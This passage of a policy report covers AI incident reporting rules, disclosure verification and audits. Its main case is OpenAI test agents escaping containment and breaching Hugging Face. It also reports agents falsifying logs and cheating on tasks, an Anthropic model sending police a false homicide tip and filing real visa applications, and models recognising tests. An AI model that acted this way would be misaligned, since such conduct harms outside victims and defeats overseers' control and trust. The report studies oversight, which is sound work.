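Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported that on 22 August OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes the change of position. OpenAI had a good argument for the amendment, but it also had an interest in it, because it had already made its own incident public and a stricter law would make its competitors do the same.

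A company can set its own, wider threshold for incidents. A developer might define an incident as any case where an agent gets past a control meant to contain it, or acts on an outside system without permission. A hospital might count every case where an allergy is missing from a patient's record. Neither definition requires anyone to first work out the agent's motives or estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

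### What counts in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. According to Fischer and Presta, an incident is serious if it causes death or injury, disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes fundamental rights or seriously harms property. California requires a report only if the incident also involves deception, loss of control or a catastrophe. If a chatbot's medical advice killed one person, its developer might have to tell the AI Office but would probably not have to tell California.

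The Hugging Face incident does not fit this list easily either. Under the European Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office anyway.

OpenAI has not always reported incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, it did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach in Australia. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. A vague definition of a reportable incident leaves much of the choice to the company, and the AI Office cannot ask about an incident it doesn't know about.

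Once the Office knows about an incident, it can press for more information. Fischer and Presta write that the Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Uuk writes, more cautiously, that the Commission requested additional information, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary route to compliance, sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". As published in July 2025, it gives a developer two days to make a first report about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The time runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

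### When the clock starts

California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but does not define discovery. If the law had covered what happened at OpenAI, the company could have had to report by any of these dates, depending on which event counted as discovery.

| Event that starts the clock | Deadline after 15 days | Deadline after 72 hours |
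|---|---|---|
| A team notices irregular activity, about 26 May | About 10 June | About 29 May |
| First security alert, 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| Second alert, 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |
| OpenAI finds evidence of its agents' involvement, 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |

The agents began entering Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report before then if the clock had started at any of the first three starting points, while a 15-day deadline would have done so only from the first. If the clock starts when the developer learns that its agents have harmed someone else, even a report made within an hour comes too late to prevent that harm.

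A company is safest if it counts the reporting deadline from when any employee has good evidence of the event, even if no one has yet decided that it qualifies. It can state in its first report that it is still assessing the event. SB 53 allows a developer to amend its report later.

A short reporting deadline does not help if nobody notices the incident. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the dates for one of them. In July a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Anthropic could perhaps have met a 15-day deadline that started at detection, but the police had by then held the false tip for more than two months, and they criticised the delay.

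An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Fischer and Presta report that the company had known about the breach for a month by then. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

An incident report should give the dates when the event happened, when the company discovered it and when it told those affected. If the company took a long time to discover the event, it needs better monitoring. If it took a long time to tell those affected after discovering the event, it probably needs someone with the authority to send an unfinished report.

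### Whom to tell first

The first call should go to whoever can limit the harm. Within the company, that is the person who can stop the system. Outside the company, it is usually the victim, who can close the entry point, check for damage and warn others.

Hugging Face's post of 16 July is a good example of how to warn people early. The company did not know which model had driven the attack and was still checking whether the attackers had reached customers' data. But it told users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and to review recent activity on their accounts. Users could do both without knowing who was behind the attack. The company had also told law enforcement.

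According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI informed the Australian government about the Medicare breach by writing to a general public inbox, where a message may wait for days. A company should find the affected organisation's security contact, telephone if possible, and keep trying until a named person confirms that they have understood. It should not record the victim as informed before then.

The recipient may need to act even if nobody broke into its systems. In May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website. None went through, and Anthropic itself reported them to the government, but only Anthropic knew that the applications were false. Similarly, the Philadelphia police could not safely discard the homicide tip until they knew who had sent it.

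Software developers have reported security flaws to one another for decades, and everyone involved knows what to send and to whom. OpenAI, for example, told the maker of the affected software about a security flaw one day after the second alert, on 6 July. Few people yet know what to do when they discover that an agent has misbehaved, so the company has to write down the steps.

The next step is to tell the authorities, but this comes first if somebody is in danger. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Other laws can apply to incidents that fall outside SB 53. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) notes that all 50 American states require companies to notify people about breaches of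 certain personal data, but that a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no harm or data breach, may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

### What to report

On California's form, a developer must report the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could do this in four sentences without telling the state whether the incident was likely to happen again.

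Arnold and Llerena list questions that a more useful report would answer. Some concern how worrying the behaviour was, such as how hard it was for the models to get out of the test environment, what instructions they had, and how they differed from the public versions. Others are about the company: how it noticed the behaviour, how long it took to respond, whether it had seen anything similar before, and whether it had secured the test properly. A regulator also needs to know whether the harm is continuing and what has to happen before the tests restart.

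No company can answer all of this on the first day, and trying to do so could delay the repair. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report once the company has resolved the incident. The supplier of the hospital's summary tool might begin like this (the details are invented):

> 14 May, 4:10 pm. Since 9 May, version 4.2 of the summary tool has sometimes left out allergies for patients transferred from another hospital. A pharmacist told us at 11:30 this morning, and we switched the tool off for these patients at 1:05 pm. It wrote 212 summaries for transferred patients at your hospital, which we list in the attached file. Please check them against the original notes, starting with patients who are still on a ward. We do not yet know how many are wrong or whether anyone has been harmed. We found a similar fault in March and believed we had fixed it. We will write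 again by noon tomorrow.

The hospital can start work within minutes. It needs the sentence about March to decide whether to trust the next repair. A lawyer might want to remove that sentence, but leaving it out would look much worse later.

Early notices often contain mistakes. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that one of the models involved was a "pre-release" model, which it did not name. A week later it added that this was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI put these dated updates at the top of the original page, so readers can see what changed. Other companies could do the same, because silently editing a statement makes people doubt the parts that were right.

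The first statement was less satisfactory in what it left out. It did not mention the activity in May or the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, so a reader could easily have assumed that OpenAI had no warning. If the company had not yet pieced the history together, it could have written that it was still checking for earlier signs.

### What evidence to keep

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack because it and Hugging Face had both kept records. Some items in files OpenAI's responders had preserved matched items Hugging Face had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from. Without these records, the two companies might have kept investigating the same attack separately.

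Repairs can destroy evidence, since the quickest way to clean an affected computer is often to erase it. Before starting repairs, responders should copy what they will need to reconstruct the event. For an AI agent, this includes its instructions, its actions, any written reasoning, the exact version of the model and which safeguards were on. They must store the copies where the agent cannot change them, which matters more now that investigators have caught agents falsifying logs.

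Companies often forget to record what people decided. The most useful record from 27 June may be the one explaining why staff allowed the test to continue. They may have had a good reason, given what they knew then, but if nobody wrote it down, investigators have to rely on memories that later events have influenced.

The hospital's supplier should keep the original notes, the summaries and the version number long enough to cover faults that people notice late. If it deletes everything after 30 days, it cannot investigate a fault that takes 60 days to notice.

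### When to tell the public

Incident reports filed with California are exempt from public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The state may share them with the legislature and the governor, and from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary without company names. If few incidents meet the threshold, the first summary may contain very little.

Publishing an incident can prevent harm in ways that a confidential report cannot. According to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test logs. Anthropic found three cases where its models had entered real organisations' systems, then stopped the testing and notified the organisations. If OpenAI had told only the state, Anthropic might not have reviewed its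 logs.

A company can have good reasons to delay reporting an incident, for instance if a flaw is still unfixed, the police have asked for time, or a victim has not yet been told. These reasons usually last only days. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. This gave readers reason to wonder what else the company had not disclosed.

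A sensible default is to publish a short statement as soon as the victims know about the incident and can protect themselves, and to add technical details after the repair. OpenAI did roughly this in July, publishing its first statement one day after it told Hugging Face.

### The federal steps of October 2026

After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting them. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires such reports, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

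The day after Michael's appointment, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls or security measures. An incident can meet this definition even if nobody outside the company is harmed.

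This definition fits the recent cases much better than California's. The visa applications look like a control incident, although they hurt nobody. At OpenAI, the events behind the 5 July alert would probably have qualified before the agents reached Hugging Face.

The practices exclude incidents that an outsider mainly caused, for example by hiding instructions in a document. A report should make clear whether someone manipulated the system, because the remedies differ. A better filter may stop hidden instructions, but it will not help much with an agent that breaks the rules on its own.

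The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. They provide channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the government.

Voluntary practices could gain some legal force through California. SB 53 lets the state accept a federal guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the document's reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, and would violate state law if it broke that standard. California would first have to decide whether the October practices are strict enough.

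### GovAI's recommendations

In September, the research organisation GovAI examined the gaps that the Hugging Face incident had exposed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations to governments:

1. Require companies to report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events.
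4. Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Most of these follow directly from the events of the summer. The agents escaped during an internal test, and Hugging Face could not tell whose they were. OpenAI allowed an outside investigation but limited its scope, and Anthropic learned of the danger only because OpenAI chose to publish. Rules on near misses and safe harbour are harder to get right, because a badly designed rule could make reporting worse.

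### Would near misses swamp the regulator?

The number of near misses depends almost entirely on how they are defined. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 used information from four large developers to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An official could read 44 reports in a week. But suppose a developer's agents complete 100,000 tasks a day and cheat in 0.8% of them, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests. If every cheat counted as a near miss, that developer alone would file 800 reports a day, or almost 300,000 a year.

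The federal practices limit near misses to events that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. This helps, but companies could still disagree about what was foreseeable. A clearer rule would require an individual report only when an agent got past a control meant to contain it or reached an outside system. For everything else, the company would report a quarterly count and the total number of tasks. As Arnold and Llerena suggest, a regulator could also stop asking for reports on types of events it already understands well.

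Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report what its responders found on 27 June. With a 72-hour deadline, the report would have reached a regulator by 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The regulator might well not have intervened, since OpenAI's own staff knew the facts and let the test continue. But writing the report might itself have helped, because someone senior would have had to sign a description of agents breaking through the company's controls, and might have connected it with what the team had seen in May.

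With a filter like this one, the objection about overload is manageable, provided that the regulator has enough staff to read the reports.

### Would safe harbour let companies off?

Hoefer explains that a candid report is risky for the company that writes it because it may reveal exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. A prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer would want to prove these facts, so the company's lawyers have good reason to make the report vague or delay it.

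If the law protects companies that report incidents, though, a reckless developer could report one and escape punishment, and the victims might have no way to recover their losses. Hugging Face had to rebuild systems and investigate the attack, and it would be unfair if OpenAI could avoid responsibility by reporting the attack.

American aviation has a workable compromise. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others since 1976. It has no power to punish pilots, so they can report to it more freely than to the aviation regulator. The regulator generally does not fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

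Waiving penalties for those who report incidents would motivate AI developers less than it motivates pilots. A pilot mainly wants to keep her licence, which the regulator can promise. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a large AI developer, so waiving it would encourage few reports. Developers probably worry more about lawsuits, lost customers, and investigations such as the one California's attorney general has opened into the OpenAI incident. A government could protect them from lawsuits and investigations only by limiting what victims and prosecutors can do.

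Under the fairest arrangement, nobody could use a company's early, honest incident report as evidence against it, but victims could still sue over the company's conduct and prove their case using logs and witnesses. The company would lose this protection if it hid important facts, acted recklessly or failed to fix the problem. The protection would not cover harm that had already reached someone outside the company.

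If this rule had applied in June, OpenAI could have reported the first alert without giving its opponents evidence. If it had then kept testing without fixing the problem, it would have been fully exposed to a claim from Hugging Face. The company would therefore have had reasons to report on 27 June and to stop the test. GovAI is right to recommend a trial first, because it is still uncertain whether the protection would persuade companies to report more. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their worst incidents without it.

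## Checking whether a disclosure is true

A company could follow all the advice so far and still mislead its readers, because it can invent specific details, such as a sample size, as easily as it can make vague claims. Readers can check a disclosure in five main ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Means of checking | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing it with earlier statements | Contradictions, dropped measures and impossible figures | A falsehood that the company repeats consistently |
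| Repeating a test | Wrong claims about a system that outsiders can use | Claims about internal models, staff and decisions |
| Third-party assessment with privileged access | Errors and selective reporting in the areas examined | Anything outside the agreed scope, and careful concealment |
| Inspection by a regulator | Facts in records that the company would rather not share | Problems the inspectors don't know to look for |
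| Legal penalties for falsehood | Nothing directly, though they discourage lying | Vague statements, and lies worth more than the fine |

The order is only a rough guide, because outsiders with a more realistic test can catch what regulators miss. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that Volkswagen diesel cars polluted far more on ordinary roads than in the official laboratory tests. The cars' software recognised the official test and reduced emissions while it lasted. AI models can also recognise tests.

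### Checks that need no permission

Comparing statements takes almost no effort. The hospital buyer can put the supplier's new test results beside last year's and check whether the supplier has dropped a measure or changed a threshold. She should keep dated copies, because companies edit their web pages.

She can also check whether a figure is possible. If the supplier tested 300 summaries, the omission rate could be 0.33% or 0.67% but not 0.5%, because 0.5% would mean one and a half faulty summaries. When Nick Brown and James Heathers used a similar check on averages in published psychology papers, about half of the 71 papers they could test contained at least one impossible average. Most such errors are probably innocent, but they are a good reason to ask for the original counts.

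Somebody has to repeat the measurement to catch a false figure that is possible and consistent. Suppose the supplier claims an omission rate of 0.2% and the hospital's pharmacist checks 500 summaries. If the claim is true, she should expect to find one omission. She would also have a 26% chance of finding two or more, so two would not be suspicious. The chance of finding five or more is about 0.4%, so five omissions would probably mean that the claim is wrong or that her hospital's notes are harder to summarise. She could then run the tool on some of the supplier's test notes to find out which.

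She can do this only with a system she can use. Somebody has to go inside the company to test a model that a developer keeps for its own research, or to find out whether the head of testing could really have blocked a release.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine records of what the agents had done. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI chose the 18-day period, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate.

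| What the researchers examined | What they agreed to leave out |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and with what instructions | How well OpenAI's safeguards worked |
| What the agents did, and their reasoning | How far the security breach went |
| Whether the agents hid their actions or worked together | How well OpenAI investigated, and what it planned to fix |
| Whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour | Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern |

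Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the incident from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warning signs in May and the further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. This may be because almost all the records the researchers reviewed were from 7 July or later.

The choice of questions mattered even more than the dates. OpenAI decided to continue testing after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Both decisions fell within the 18 days, but the researchers had agreed not to examine how the company responded.

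Within these limits, the reviewers checked their evidence carefully. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check whether this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from a separate record of the agents' communications and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

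Any assessor can check the files a company provides against a second record that the company compiled for another purpose. A company can easily leave awkward files out of what it gives an auditor, but it is harder to make the omissions match the second record.

The researchers still depended heavily on OpenAI. They could not run the main model involved or search the company's systems themselves. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days on site, so they gave much of the analysis to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which they warned was often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR states on the first page that every removal important to its conclusions is noted in the text.

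### Should an investigator accept such terms?

The best argument for accepting the terms is that there would probably have been no outside investigation otherwise. METR had no legal right to enter OpenAI, and without its report the public would have had to rely mainly on the two companies' own accounts. METR's access also grew from a planned two days to six as the work went on. A tolerable experience with its first investigators may make a company more willing to invite others and agree to wider terms.

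A company can choose the questions and still get credit for an independent investigation. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job, but that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI, not the researchers, for the terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that legislators require this after serious incidents if companies don't offer it.

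METR supplied perhaps the strongest evidence for this side. It disclosed that it needs good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators. Investigators who need a company's invitation have a reason to be lenient, even if they are honest. METR's concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

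On balance METR was right to accept, because it could publish the terms, list the excluded topics and tell readers whether the redactions mattered. An investigator who cannot do all three should refuse, because readers could not tell whether the investigation was narrow or thorough. The company has to describe the work just as carefully. OpenAI could fairly say that outsiders had examined its agents' conduct, but not that they had examined the conduct of the company itself.

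Someone the company did not invite has to examine its conduct after a serious incident. An invited investigator is poorly placed to do this because the people who negotiate the terms of the investigation may be the ones whose decisions are in question.

### How much an audit can prove

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of whole companies. Outside experts would get secure access to confidential information, check the company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. The paper defines four levels of assurance, meaning how confident the auditor can be in the conclusions.

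| Level | Typical work | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks testing one system, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months of work on systems and company practices, including interviews and repeats of the company's own tests | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
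| 3. High | Years of monitoring, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

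Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and level 2 soon for the companies with the most advanced systems. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible during 2027 if investment began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

The biggest difference is between levels 2 and 3. Audits at levels 1 and 2 can find mistakes but will probably not detect a company determined to deceive. At level 1, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. A company that says it was "independently audited" should give the level, because the phrase could describe three weeks of testing or several years of surveillance.

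METR's investigation doesn't fit neatly into any level. METR read agents' unedited reasoning and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, which is more access than a typical level 1 audit provides. But it studied one incident for six days on site and learned little about the rest of the company. When access is this uneven, giving the basis for each conclusion is more useful than assigning a single level to the whole report.

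An audit can also be right about one part of a company and mislead readers about the rest. A developer might protect its public service well but not the servers that store its model weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had praised. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at computing hardware and decision-making as well as models.

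Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days. An auditor of the hospital's summary tool should list the changes that would invalidate her findings, such as a new underlying model or a different filter. The supplier should have to tell customers when any of these changes happens.

Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, which would get more work if there were more auditing. The distinction between finding mistakes and finding fraud is still sound, since financial auditors make a similar one. But a government planning to require audits should get its own cost estimates.

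### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if her fee doesn't depend on the result. Some rules for financial auditors treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. These limits would be hard to meet in frontier AI, where there are few clients. An auditor with six equally large clients and no other work would get about 17% of her income from each. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to find ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit, and would require this from level 3 upwards.

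METR took no money from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models during the investigation. METR could not pay salaries with the credits, so they are a much weaker incentive than a fee. It was still right to disclose them, because $400,000 is about the price of a level 1 audit.

A reader should ask who chose the systems, dates and questions an audit covered, and what the auditor requested but did not get. OpenAI added one of METR's seven questions, about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, but the answer could also make the company look less responsible for that behaviour. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should be free to widen the scope when she finds something unexpected. If the company refuses access without a good reason, she should count the refusal against it.

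The right to publish matters because a company that can withhold bad reports will show readers only the good ones. Suppose a flawed tool has a 30% chance of passing a weak audit. If the company commissions three such audits, and their results are independent, the tool has a 66% chance of passing at least one. The company should be able to correct factual errors and protect real secrets, but not to change the conclusions or stop publication.

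An auditor can answer all three questions in one paragraph (the details are invented):

> The supplier paid us $90,000, or 6% of our income this year, to audit version 4.2 of the summary tool. We chose the hospitals and the 2,000 notes. The supplier refused to show us its complaints file, so we cannot confirm its claim that it received 41 complaints. It read our draft, corrected two dates and removed a description of its filter. It could not change our conclusions or prevent us from publishing them. Our findings do not apply to any later version.

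The refusal is the part the supplier would most like to remove. It tells the buyer which document to ask for before she signs.

### "Trust but verify" in California

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53's "trust but verify" approach as a response to a dilemma. Rules written too early may be bad and hard to remove, but waiting for better evidence could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence in the meantime, with public bodies checking what companies disclose.

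Methods for checking disclosures are much less developed than the trust placed in them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call California's law a critical first step, but conclude that the state will have to strengthen how it evaluates AI and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which would give outsiders even less time to check a company's claims.

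*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local.

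California came close to requiring audits. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which included annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The July 2025 version of SB 53 also required annual audits, but legislators removed them before passing the bill that September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. Instead of audits, the final law requires developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used none.

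The law could have required every frontier developer to hire an auditor, with a start date a few years away. There were good reasons not to require this at once. Few people are qualified to do these audits, and nobody has agreed on detailed standards, so some developers would have bought a superficial audit and advertised it as proof of safety. A later start date would have dealt with much of this problem, and the prospect of guaranteed work would have encouraged new auditors to train.

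SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Illinois already requires them in its own frontier AI law.

California has prepared for voluntary audits. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one law that creates state-approved auditors and another that requires anyone who audits AI to join a register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. If someone sues a developer over harm, the court may consider an audit by a state-approved auditor, but the audit doesn't settle whether the developer is liable. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, including auditors who work inside the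 companies.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

A regulator with legal powers can demand information that an invited investigator has to request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as an agency spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

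According to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, each of the FTC's demands is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. This combination is good for checking disclosures because investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its engineers told each other, which none of METR's seven questions allowed.

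The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It generally treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions, and it does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. SB 53, by contrast, excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A false accuracy figure in an advertisement is an obvious target for the FTC, but a false claim about how a developer supervises its internal research may be harder to pursue, because few customers choose a product based on that supervision.

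The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It had also warned them that it would probably face a disproportionate share of government scrutiny. Whether or not that is fair, an agency that chooses whom to inspect can choose for political reasons, so it should publish its reasons for each investigation when it ends.

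The FTC may also learn from earlier investigators. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which cites CBS News, reports that the agency planned to request information from METR. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. If the FTC obtained the private report, it could judge whether the public version left out anything important.

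The subpoenas do not mean that either company has broken the law. The FTC may not understand what it receives. The two companies' answers to its 50-page demands could fill many thousands of pages, and the agency needs people who can tell a routine test failure from a hidden danger.

### What a false statement costs

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and only the attorney general can bring a case. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) confirms that the limit applies to reporting and disclosure failures. Anthropic's securities filing shows revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so 170 maximum fines would equal 1% of that quarter's revenue.

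The maximum fine for one violation is also no more than the cost of a level 2 audit. If a company thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, its expected fine for a false statement would be at most $100,000, a third of the price of the cheapest level 1 audit. A fine based on revenue or a higher chance of detection would deter false statements better.

For a first deceptive statement, the FTC usually seeks an order that forbids the company to repeat it, and can then seek fines if the company disobeys. On 14 October a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A company caught lying could also lose customers, and if it sells shares, investors could sue it.

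All these penalties work best against precise claims. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found it to be 53% accurate on general text. If Workado had promised only "industry-leading detection", the FTC would have had a much harder case. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to publish no figures. Laws and contracts have to require them, because otherwise the threat of punishment encourages companies to be vague.

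### New York City's hiring law

A duty to disclose can also fail because hardly anyone obeys it. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool in advance. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

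For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit results from 18 (less than 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. Some probably used no such software. Others may have decided that their software was exempt, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or carries more weight than anything else in the decision. Employers make this assessment themselves and don't have to publish it. They call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds nothing on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

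The city's consumer protection department could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. An audit published by the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, in December 2025 found that the department had received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right place. An applicant who never received a notice would also have had little reason to suspect that software had ranked her.

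The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies against the same law and found at least 17 possible cases, so the difference probably came from how closely each looked.

The law would be much easier to check if every large employer had to publish either its audit results or a signed statement that it uses no tool covered by the law, with a reason. Anyone could then see that an employer that published neither was in violation, and a regulator would have a specific claim to disprove if a statement were false. New York State's RAISE Act partly does this for AI developers by requiring each large one to file a statement with the state. California requires no such filing, so someone who cannot find a developer's safety framework may not know whether the developer is breaking SB 53 or is too small for it to apply.

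## Finding out whether disclosure changes what people do

A disclosure can be true and still achieve nothing if nobody reads it or its readers can't act on it. Fung and his colleagues describe a cycle in which readers receive, understand and act on information, and the organisation then responds. An evaluation could check for each of these steps. There is little evidence from AI so far, because California's law is less than a year old and AI companies change so much at once that it is hard to attribute any one change to a disclosure.

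The best evidence comes from older laws that required some companies, but not similar ones, to disclose a fact. Suppose injuries fall by 20% at the companies covered by such a law and by 8% at the others. Researchers attribute the difference of 12 percentage points to the law, assuming that injuries would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and its results are only as reliable as that assumption.

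### Mine safety records

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. In response, Congress required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety violations in those reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the owner must also file a separate notice within four business days. Investors could already find the same records on the government's mine safety website, which had published them since 2000, typically within a day of each inspection.

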